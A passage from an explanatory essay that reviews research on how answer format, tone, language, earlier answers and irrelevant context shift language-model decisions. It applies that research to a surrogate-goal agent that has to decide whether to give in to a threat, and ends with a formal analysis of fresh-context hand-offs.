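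To measure how unusual a model's answers are, Parikh used surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share among the other models' answers. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2 bits. Asking for JSON lowered the average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the models agreed with each other more. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. It changed for insects, board games and dances, where the most common answer in chat had a relatively small share. For insects, it changed from "ant", with 43% of the answers in chat, to "butterfly", with 60% in JSON.

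Individual models changed much more than you would expect from these totals. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer in chat other than the most common one overall, and ran each case another 20 times in both chat and JSON. Asking for JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 76 cases (53%), and the model often switched to the most common answer. The 53% applies only to these unusual preferences, not to answers in general.

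Models also showed preferences in JSON that they did not show in chat. Asked for a colour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 said "cerulean" in all 20 JSON replies and in none of 20 chat replies. Asked for a fruit in chat, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both named mango every time. In JSON, Terra switched to apple in all 20 runs, while Fable stayed with mango in 19. Both are 2026 models, so strong style effects are not confined to old or small models.

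Parikh also tested three more data formats and, as a control, an answer in square brackets:

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal, in bits | Share of "serendipity" when asked to pick any word |
|---|---|---|
| One word in chat | (baseline) | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09, not significant | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09, not significant | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

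YAML and CSV had no clear effect on average, which suggests that looking like data isn't enough to make models more conventional. Models learn to deliver answers to other software in JSON and XML, for instance when they call a tool, so Parikh attributes most of the effect to that later training. The original training text seems to contribute too, since all four data formats made "serendipity" more common when the question was completely open (last column).

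Parikh checked how often each model repeated itself and found that this hardly changed on average, which is evidence against the possibility that some services made the model less random when they saw a request for data. Forcing the output to be valid JSON also added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it. The main weakness is that Parikh used only one wording for each format, so a different request for JSON might have a different effect.

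The study shows that register can completely change a model's choice when nothing else determines it, as when the model is asked to name a colour. David's decision involves money and reasons, and the study provides little evidence of how far register can move a decision with good arguments on one side. Answer format can also matter in more serious settings, including for scores on safety tests. In the surrogate goal experiment, any such effect should cancel out if the third call asks for the answer in the same format after both kinds of threat.

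### Changing the tone of a serious question

Medical questions have higher stakes, and doctors can judge whether a change of tone should affect the answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patient descriptions to sound more emotional or colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. Other rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender. Five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority verdict of three physicians on the original description.

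GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than the individual physicians. The emotional or colloquial rewrites lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate on the original descriptions but lost at most 3.6 points under any rewrite. High accuracy on neutrally written cases therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore tone.

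A rewrite may accidentally make symptoms sound worse, which could change the right answer. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this was almost guaranteed because the cases were selected for stable verdicts. As the researchers acknowledge, a yes-or-no verdict can also stay the same when a case has become somewhat more serious, so the remaining drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone. It is still decent evidence that tone affects these models, all of which are older than the current generation.

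*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported a similar result earlier. Changing the language style while keeping the clinical content consistent altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. Summaries written by a model, however, changed people's decisions but not models'.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played ten rounds of a public goods game in English or Vietnamese. Between 40% and 60% cooperated at the start in both languages, but cooperation then fell faster in Vietnamese. This may be because two translations can describe the same payoffs yet resemble very different training text. Models may also understand one language better, so the result is only suggestive evidence that register affects choices.

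### Does game theory in the context lead to game-theoretic choices?

The studies so far make the suspicion about style plausible, but none involves game-theoretic prose. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. GPT-5.1 wrote its 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each based on one of six simple two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The model being tested reads about 300 words from one player's perspective and picks an action, then does the same for the other player.

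Many of the scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. In Chicken, each player can yield or press on, and both do worst if neither yields. This game has two equilibria, and exactly one player yields in each.

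Cobben and colleagues compared a story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoffs alone. Averaged over 14 models, adding payoffs to stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken raised the share of equilibrium outcomes by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of outcomes that were best for the two players combined by 10.6 points. Most of the effect came from the GPT-5 models and three others, whose share of best combined outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two other models hardly changed, while Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

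With the bare payoffs, 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas ended in mutual defection, up from about 29% for the same models with the story. In Chicken there was almost no change on average:

| Games with the best combined outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma, story | Prisoner's Dilemma, bare payoffs | Chicken, story | Chicken, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% |
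| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 71% | 24% |
| Average of 14 models | 50% | 3% | 77% | 79% |

So a game-theoretic presentation seems to lead models to do what a textbook would recommend, rather than making them more aggressive in general. The textbook answer to a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Chicken has no action that is best whatever the other player does, but yielding avoids the crash. A threat is closer to Chicken, since both sides lose if David refuses and ScamCo carries it out. It would be hard to predict from the Chicken results whether game theory in the context would make David's agent pay more or less often, because Grok and Llama 3.2 3B changed by a lot in opposite directions. The effect may well depend on the model.

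Removing the story also removes information. In the weapons scenario, a model can consider accidental escalation and civilians, but with bare payoffs it can consider only the two players' numbers. A model could reasonably defect in the bare game and cooperate in the story, so the 91% provides very little evidence about the effect of style.

Adding numbers to the complete story is a better test, because the story already makes clear how each player ranks the outcomes. That ranking is enough to show that a player does better by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers add only how much better or worse each outcome is. In every Prisoner's Dilemma in the set, they confirm that mutual cooperation has the highest total, which gives a model that cares about both players another reason to cooperate. So the new facts alone can't easily explain the shift towards defection.

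Explanations other than style are still possible. Numbers make the payoffs easier to compare, although the model could already have worked out the comparison from the story. The model may also take the payoffs to include everything that matters, including any moral harm, which would give it a reason to stop considering that harm separately. Cobben and colleagues think that showing the payoffs activates a more self-interested way of reasoning. Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit the other two.

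The written reasoning of four models gives some evidence about how game-theoretic language itself affects choices. The models reasoned about maximising their own payoff much more often before bad joint outcomes than before good ones. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used concepts such as equilibrium and dominant strategy most often, reached mutual cooperation in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, compared with 8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 13% for Qwen3 30B. Comparisons between models can't establish causation, but a model can evidently use game-theoretic concepts often and still cooperate when game theory recommends defecting.

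The simple prompt in the surrogate goal experiment also changed responses to ordinary threats. Knowing that a threat is harmless can't explain this change. The style hypothesis could explain it, but so could the instructions and arguments in the prompt. Shaw and colleagues' results with neutral texts suggest that the extra length of the context could also be responsible.

To separate information from style, an experiment would have to vary them independently. David's agent could decide about the same rumour threat, with the same instructions, after each of four introductions:

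| | ScamCo's plan to burn money left out | ScamCo's plan to burn money mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | A | B |
| Game-theoretic prose | C | D |

The difference between A and B would measure the effect of the information in everyday prose, and the difference between A and C would measure the effect of the style. D would show whether the two effects add up or strengthen each other. All the introductions should be the same length, and one more condition should have no introduction, to measure the effect of extra text itself.

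If researchers ran each of the 101 scenarios from the surrogate goal experiment 20 times per condition, the difference between two average rates of giving in would have a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an average shift of 5 points. They would also need to compare the conditions scenario by scenario, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with squared differences, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

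Writing the introduction for C would be the hard part. Game theory about threats usually includes arguments, such as that paying once invites further demands. Such an argument would give the model a reason to refuse, so the introduction would have to discuss something unrelated, such as auctions, in the same technical style. Rewording can also easily add facts. In one part of their study, Cobben and colleagues described the same arrangements between players in four styles, but the version meant to emphasise credibility also says that the other party has a strong record of keeping its commitments, which is a good reason to trust it.

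Neither Oesterheld and colleagues nor Cobben and colleagues ran a comparison separating the two influences in this way. The result would matter to anyone who wants to keep the whole task in one context, because better wording could remove the effect of style but not that of information.

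## How earlier answers and irrelevant text change later ones

A single chain of thought also contains text with no bearing on the final question. By the time David's agent decides whether to pay, it has already written down whether it detected a surrogate threat, and its context may include text from earlier jobs. If this irrelevant text still affects the decision, a developer can't make a single chain safe just by wording the instructions about surrogate goals more carefully.

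### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's own earlier replies can make its later ones worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task of very easy steps. The context starts with a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

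Small error rates add up over many turns. A model that is right 99% of the time on each turn gets through 100 turns without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so an earlier wrong total didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

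Both the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history without errors, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy. The more errors they put into a history of the same length, the further accuracy fell. They use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own mistakes.

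We might expect this from a program that continues text, because a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one. It happens even in large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have more than 600 billion parameters. Both were nearly perfect after an error-free history but got worse as the share of errors in that history rose.

When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, the model performed better the fewer turns they kept. This works for a running total because each step needs only the latest total. Dropping older turns both removes old errors and shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which of the two improved performance.

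Asking the model to recheck its previous total on every turn worked less well. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The old mistakes were still in the context during each check, which is one reason a developer might have a new session review the work.

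Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each reply, removed the effect. In this mode, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models for a chain of thought didn't remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), which may make them aim for a correct answer more than a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh, and the reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

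Leading models now usually reason this way, so self-conditioning on simple sums may no longer be much of a problem. The result is less reassuring for David's agent, because whether David should pay has no single right answer that a model can work out again from the words in the context, as it can with a running total. And in a single chain of thought, the earlier text and the decision are part of the same reasoning, so no software deletes that text before the model decides.

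### A series of earlier judgements

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments", studied judgement calls. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They saw each item either on its own or after 5 to 50 similar questions with the answers already filled in. Those earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and every condition ran ten times.

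In 15.3% of the comparisons, a model's most common answer with a history differed from its most common answer without one. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because models gave the same answer in about 97% of repeated runs without a history.

Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no" and concludes that models tend to follow the earlier answers. The scores don't support this. For histories that were mostly "no" or evenly split, the score is the change in the probability of "no", but for histories that were mostly "yes" it is the change in the probability of "yes". The averages were −11.3, −10.1 and +5.3 points, and the five-point figure combines all three. On a common scale they look quite different:

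| Earlier answers | Average change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points |

So every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a history of rejections did so the most. Two of Temkit's other results fit this reading. In a separate test on code, both "yes" and "no" histories raised the probability of "yes" in the two models tested. GPT-4.1 Nano also always rejected five rude or dismissive comments when given them alone, but always accepted them after ten mostly negative verdicts.

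Contrast may be part of the reason, since a merely rude comment looks acceptable after nine threats and insults. But contrast can't explain why earlier approvals also made approval more likely, so the presence of earlier judgements seems to have a separate effect.

Extra text alone accounts for only part of that effect. When Temkit replaced the 50 evenly split judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, the shift in answers on code shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

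Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as fifty, so trimming the history to the last few turns may help very little here, although it helped with the running total.

The effect also looks largest on items where the model was initially undecided, but this is partly an artefact. With only ten runs per condition, answers near 50% vary a lot by chance, so these items would show larger differences even if the history had no effect.

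In a more realistic test, three models judged 21 items in a single conversation, with their own answers as the history. In one version, the seven clearly good items came first, followed by seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. The probability of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% in the last third. Temkit presents this as bias that builds up as the model's answers accumulate, but a model that judged each item in a separate conversation would also approve the first items and reject the last, because the items get worse.

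An appendix to the study acknowledges this problem. The comparison with separate conversations suggests that the history had little effect. The average difference was 1.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, although shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Alternating good and bad items removed the visible drift over the conversation, but the average difference from separate conversations was 11.6 points.

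If the shop processed all its complaints in one conversation, a borderline refund for a kettle could depend on which customers had written in earlier. The effect would be hard to notice, because each decision might look reasonable on its own.

### One earlier word

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, reduced the history to a single answer. A model gets a question such as "Is chess a sport?", with "Yes" or "No" inserted as its own reply, and then a second question, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The two versions of the context differ in only one token. Armstrong tested 22 models on 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 subjects, including foods, animals and social groups.

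The measure, called coupling, uses log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of answering "yes" to the second question, its log-odds are $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The coupling is

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{first answer "Yes"}) - \ell(\text{first answer "No"}).$$

A positive value means that the second answer moved in the same direction as the first. The size of the average change and its direction varied widely:

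| Model | Average change in the probability of "yes", ignoring direction | Pairs in which the second answer moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, before training as an assistant | 15 points | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, after training as an assistant | 9 points | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 points | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 points | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 points | 36% |

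Part of this influence is sensible. Somebody who calls chess a sport may well be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. The main version of the prompt also had the model answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so the first answer gave some information about that adult.

Whether an earlier answer pushes the next one toward or away from it can also depend on the prompt, which is harder to justify. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12% of pairs with the survey prompt and in 81% with an ordinary assistant prompt.

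Armstrong traced most of the effect to one pattern in each model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Suppressing that pattern left at most 17% of the coupling, but in some models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own. Suppressing the pattern also requires direct access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't offer.

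The study used short questions, inserted answers and models with thinking switched off, so its figures may not carry over to an agent that reasons about a threat. But the same effect would be a problem for David. In a single chain, the detector's verdict appears before the decision, as "detected" for a surrogate threat and as something else for a default threat. That difference stays in the context even if the translation is perfect. It could plausibly move the decision by a few points, and a developer would have to test the particular model to find out in which direction.

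### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

Thinking mode protected models from their own wrong totals, but it doesn't make them insensitive to everything else in the context. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems under four conditions:

- the problem alone
- two independent problems in one message
- the problem after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays
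- the problem as the second turn of a chat, after a different problem

The models worked on 400 mathematical olympiad problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives accuracy and then the average length of the reasoning, in tokens for the problem alone and relative to that length in the other columns:

| Model and test | Alone | Two problems together | After Shakespeare | Second turn |
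|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens | 62.4%, 30% shorter | 67.8%, 43% shorter | 67.0%, 40% shorter |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | 74.8%, 29,615 tokens | 65.0%, 34% shorter | 70.8%, 21% shorter | 72.8%, 3% longer |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 78.3%, 10,762 tokens | 64.0%, 31% shorter | 57.6%, 66% shorter | 72.5%, 58% shorter |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, science | 89.6%, 12,927 tokens | 89.4%, 39% shorter | 89.6%, 16% shorter | 88.7%, 74% shorter |

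In nearly every case, the models reasoned for less time when the context contained other text. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction, 74% on the second turn, but lost only about one point of accuracy. gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points when the problem came after text from Shakespeare. Shorter reasoning sometimes only leaves out unnecessary checks, but it can lower accuracy on hard problems. When Rodionov and colleagues grouped 30 olympiad problems by difficulty, the losses were mostly in the medium and hard groups.

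Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier mathematics problems. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs made little difference in the two models tested, so the literary style probably wasn't the cause.

Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model had found an answer. With Shakespeare in the context, Qwen3-32B stated its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens, but it then did less double-checking, and the reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter.

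Rodionov and colleagues then tested whether the added text itself was responsible. The model might, for example, have written more confident reasoning with the plays in its context and stopped early because of that. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context:

| Irrelevant tokens in the context | Reasoning ended within 64 tokens | Continuation contained "wait" | Continuation contained "but" |
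|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 5% | 20% |

The partial reasoning was identical in all three rows, and only the amount of added text changed. So the earlier text influenced the model's next words directly, simply by being in the context.

Qwen3-32B's written reasoning gave almost no sign of this effect. The researchers found only a few brief remarks about the plays. In one, the model wrote that the "old data" was a play and might be "just to set the context", then went back to the mathematics. A reader could wrongly conclude that Shakespeare had made no difference, because a check the model skips leaves no trace in the text. Inspecting a chain of thought therefore can't show that earlier text had no effect.

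Removing irrelevant text later may not fully restore a model's accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that models had written when Shakespeare's plays came before the olympiad problems, added a sentence telling them to check everything again, and let them continue with or without the plays. Gemma 4 31B got 68.3% right with the plays and 71.8% without, close to its 72.7% on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 68.5% to 69.3%, well below its usual 74.5%. The plays had already affected its earlier reasoning, which was still in the context.

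Irrelevant text can disrupt even trivial tasks in a model that isn't in thinking mode. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. It made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs, and the same happened on a second machine. The blocks affected how well it processed individual records much less, if at all.

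### Telling the model to ignore something

Instead of removing text, one can tell the model to ignore it. Shaw and colleagues tried this with morally irrelevant context, and it didn't reliably help. The prompt with Shakespeare also contained a hint to ignore the plays, which it labelled "Old data" and marked the end of, but the models still cut their reasoning short.

Rodionov and colleagues also tried demanding maximum effort from the models. This made gpt-oss-120b reason about 14% longer on the olympiad problems both with and without the Shakespeare plays, so the plays still halved the length of its reasoning. When the problems followed the plays, the demand raised accuracy by about three points for Qwen3.5-27B and four for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it by two for gpt-oss-120b.

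Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested direct instructions to forget. Models read a stream of entries in 46 categories, and each new entry replaced the previous one in its category. "Visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat and finally to seascape. At the end, the models had to give the latest entry in every category. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of outdated entries grew, and the wrong answers were often outdated ones.

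Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. With 100 updates per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining errors clustered around the entries just before the instruction, as though the instruction had marked them as important. Telling the model to focus on the entries that followed, or that a new session was starting, didn't help much either. Reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons.

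A staged break in the conversation worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a fake user question asking for all the current entries, a fake reply from the model, and a new user message introducing more updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 updates per category about as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without the break. Accuracy still declined as the number of updates grew, so some interference remained. In the Shakespeare study, too, a finished problem in an earlier turn shortened the reasoning about the next one. Wang and Sun's retrieval tests date from before May 2025, and newer models may follow instructions to forget more reliably.

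A model can also disregard more than it should. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) used a simple selection task in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* Candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. After the model chooses B, the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

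Ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Many seem to have treated the withdrawal as a reason to reject B. A short chain of thought raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, though the model still excluded the candidate who had lost priority in some of the written reasoning. On a different task that involved tracking changing facts, models more often made the opposite mistake and kept an answer that was no longer correct.

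Park and colleagues then told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, verify their earlier answer or judge independently. Across four tasks, the best of these instructions improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. On the selection task, the gain in these cases reached 9.4 points, but a general request to be accurate raised accuracy by 7.0. One request to reconsider made the models worse. Llama-3.1-8B was already over 90% accurate on this task, whether the answer should stay the same or change, so withdrawing evidence without further instructions can work for some models.

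Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on selection cases where the answer should stay the same. But training on the selection task improved the corresponding cases in the other three tasks by an average of only 2 to 6 points. Another option would be to delete the withdrawn statement from the transcript, although text the model had already derived from it could remain.

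Telling David's agent to disregard how harmless burnt money is could therefore fail in two ways. The agent might still be less willing to pay, or it might overcorrect and pay more often than it would to stop the rumours.

Restating the correct information may work better than asking a model to ignore something. In one of Serval's follow-up tests, the model's latest reply appeared in the history with a count that was ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. In another test, 15 of 20 runs miscounted when the irrelevant blocks were present, but none did when the model was also reminded of the correct count.

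This favours a single chain, which restates the threat in its default form shortly before the agent decides. But a count is either right or wrong, while David's agent has to give in with the same probability as before. A reminder that is good enough for counting could still leave that probability several percentage points off.

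## What a fresh context guarantees, and what it does not

When the model makes the decision in a fresh context, the developer no longer has to rely on it to disregard the surrogate threat and the detector's verdict. The threat and the verdict can still affect the decision through the hand-off, because a model wrote the hand-off after reading them.

Let $S$ be the earlier material, $R$ the hand-off and $Y$ the response. A fresh context guarantees that

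$$P(Y \mid S, R) = P(Y \mid R).$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence of $Y$ and $S$ given $R$. Someone who knows the hand-off can't predict the response any better by also reading the earlier text. If a polite letter and a furious letter about a kettle lead to the same summary, both customers have the same chance of a refund. The earlier text can still influence the response, but only by changing the hand-off.

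The equation holds only if $R$ includes everything that reaches the last call and depends on $S$. If the shop's program sends long letters to a more capable model, the choice of model is part of the hand-off.

The earlier material can also influence the result if the program uses it to choose among responses. Suppose a checker rereads the letter and reruns the refund decision whenever an angry customer would get nothing. Every refund call has a fresh context, but the decision the customer receives still depends on the letter. Rerunning a call based only on its response doesn't cause this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, sampled again when a model's answer was in the wrong format.

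### Three things the guarantee leaves open

The earlier text may still affect the response through the summary. Suppose the summarising model writes "Angry customer reports a broken kettle" after a furious letter and "Customer reports a broken kettle" after a polite one, and the second call grants a refund 80% of the time for the first summary and 60% for the second. The equation still holds, because all letters with the same summary have the same chance of a refund. To rule out any effect for every possible model, the hand-off would need the same distribution whatever the letter contained. The shop wouldn't want that, because the decision would then have nothing to do with the fault.

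The agent may also behave differently from how the designer wants. Suppose the translator turns every threat to burn money into the same threat to leave a bad review. The hand-off no longer varies, so the details of the surrogate threat have no effect. But if the agent pays in 10% of runs to avoid a bad review and in 40% to stop rumours, it responds to the surrogate threat by paying less often than the designer wants. To guarantee the same behaviour, the hand-off has to be identical to the reference input, which is the text the last call would have received if ScamCo had threatened to spread rumours.

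The agent may behave badly even if the translation is perfect. If it would pay $3,000 to stop rumours that would cost David $200, it will also pay $3,000 to stop ScamCo from burning money.

A hand-off can also make a decision worse by leaving something out. If the summary omits that the kettle gave off sparks, the shop may refund the customer and resell a dangerous kettle. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes this limit using the data processing inequality. By this theorem, messages that a model writes from a context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does.

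In practice, a model may use a long context badly. Tran and Kiela treat this as if the model were reading a degraded version of the context, and show that well-designed messages can then preserve the relevant information better than a single pass over the degraded text. *PACE* (2026) likewise limits the argument for a single agent to cases where total reasoning tokens are fixed and the agent's reasoning doesn't get worse in longer contexts. Irrelevant text made several models reason worse in the Shakespeare experiments, so a short hand-off could help even though it contains less information.

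### When the hand-off is sometimes wrong

No detector or translator is perfect. Suppose the hand-off equals the reference input with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and is something else with probability $\varepsilon$. Write $p$ for the probability that the agent gives in after a correct hand-off, and $q$ for the average probability after a wrong one. (Here $q$ is a number and no longer stands for the instructions.) The agent then gives in to the surrogate threat with probability

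$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q = p + \varepsilon(q - p).$$

Since $p$ and $q$ both lie between 0 and 1, the result differs from $p$by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound depends on the fresh context, because in a single chain of thought the probability may differ from $p$ even when the translation is correct.

Suppose the agent pays to stop the rumours in 40% of runs. In 5% of runs, the translator fails and passes on the threat to burn money, which the agent always ignores. The agent therefore gives in to the surrogate threat with probability 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.38. With the fee and threat cost from the earlier example, this drop of two percentage points lowers ScamCo's average gain from 600 dollars to 520.

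Errors in detection and translation add up. If the detector misses 2% of surrogate threats and the translator gets 3% of the rest wrong, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or just under 5%.

The bound applies to each scenario separately, and an average error rate can hide large failures. Compare two translators that both fail 5% of the time:

| | Fails in 5% of runs of every scenario | Always fails in 5 of 100 scenarios |
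|---|---|---|
| Largest shift in any scenario | 2 points | 40 points |
| Average shift | 2 points | 2 points |
| Mean squared difference | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

Oesterheld and colleagues' measure penalises the second translator twenty times as much, which seems right for a property that is meant to hold in every case. They translate a mean squared difference of 0.001 into a change of about 3 percentage points. That is correct if the shift is the same in all 101 scenarios, but a shift of 32 points in one scenario and none in the others would produce the same score. Real failures can cluster in this way. GPT-3.5's refusals to translate left many scenarios without any usable response, even though the researchers sampled repeatedly.

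### The right meaning in other words

For this calculation, a correct hand-off has to match the reference input word for word. Rewording the threat, even without changing its meaning, could plausibly shift the decision by a few points, just as changes in tone and format shifted models' answers in the studies of register.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran into a related problem while developing their prompts. Some models took "burning money" as a metaphor for wasting it and gave in to some pointless threats, so the researchers made the prompt more explicit.

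They prompt the translator to copy everything except the threat word for word, but their worked example about the bestselling author also rewords the demand. The rewritten version gives the author's cost of executing the threat and then "the cost for us to agree". This reads more like a list of payoffs, and adding payoffs to a story changed many models' choices in the experiments by Cobben and colleagues. A translator that copies the example would make the same change every time, so averaging over many runs wouldn't remove the effect.

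Smaller differences can also appear. In David's scenario, the default threat says that spreading rumours would cost ScamCo "around" a certain amount, while the surrogate threat gives the amount without it. A translator that keeps the figure as written makes ScamCo sound slightly more precise than it would have been.

If rewording shifts the probability of giving in by at most $\delta$ when the meaning is right, the total error is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the translator's wording raises the probability from 40% to 43%, but the translator fails in 5% of runs and the agent then never pays. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.43, or about 41%, which is close to the original 40%. A translator that failed less often would make the match worse, because the probability would rise toward 43%.

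The reference input is also somewhat uncertain, since ScamCo could have worded its threat about rumours in many ways. For behaviour to be equal on average, the translator only has to produce each wording as often as ScamCo would have used it. Nobody knows those frequencies, and ScamCo could look for ways of describing the burning that lead to especially frightening translations.

A developer can reduce the problem by having the model write only the replacement for the threat and using ordinary code to insert it, which leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Another option is to rewrite default threats in the same standard wording too, so that both kinds of threat could reach the last call as the same text. But the agent might then respond differently to default threats, and Oesterheld and colleagues also wanted to keep those responses unchanged.

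### How much information gets through

A developer can also limit what the hand-off is able to carry. Mutual information, written $I(S;R)$, measures how much one learns about $S$ on average from seeing $R$, in bits. It is zero if the two are independent. If the hand-off can take only $k$ different values, then

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;R) \le \log_2 k.$$

The first inequality is the data processing inequality again, since the response gets all its information about the earlier text from the hand-off. The second holds because a choice among $k$ values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any memory that a model builds from data and then uses to answer.

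A yes-or-no hand-off carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight categories carries at most 3. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, a 100-token free-text summary could carry up to about 1,300 bits, so the bound barely limits what the summary can pass on.

But a one-bit hand-off can still let a customer's anger decide the outcome. Suppose the shop's first call outputs only "eligible" or "not eligible" and the second call always follows it. If half the letters are angry and the first call labels exactly those eligible, every angry customer gets a refund and nobody else does.

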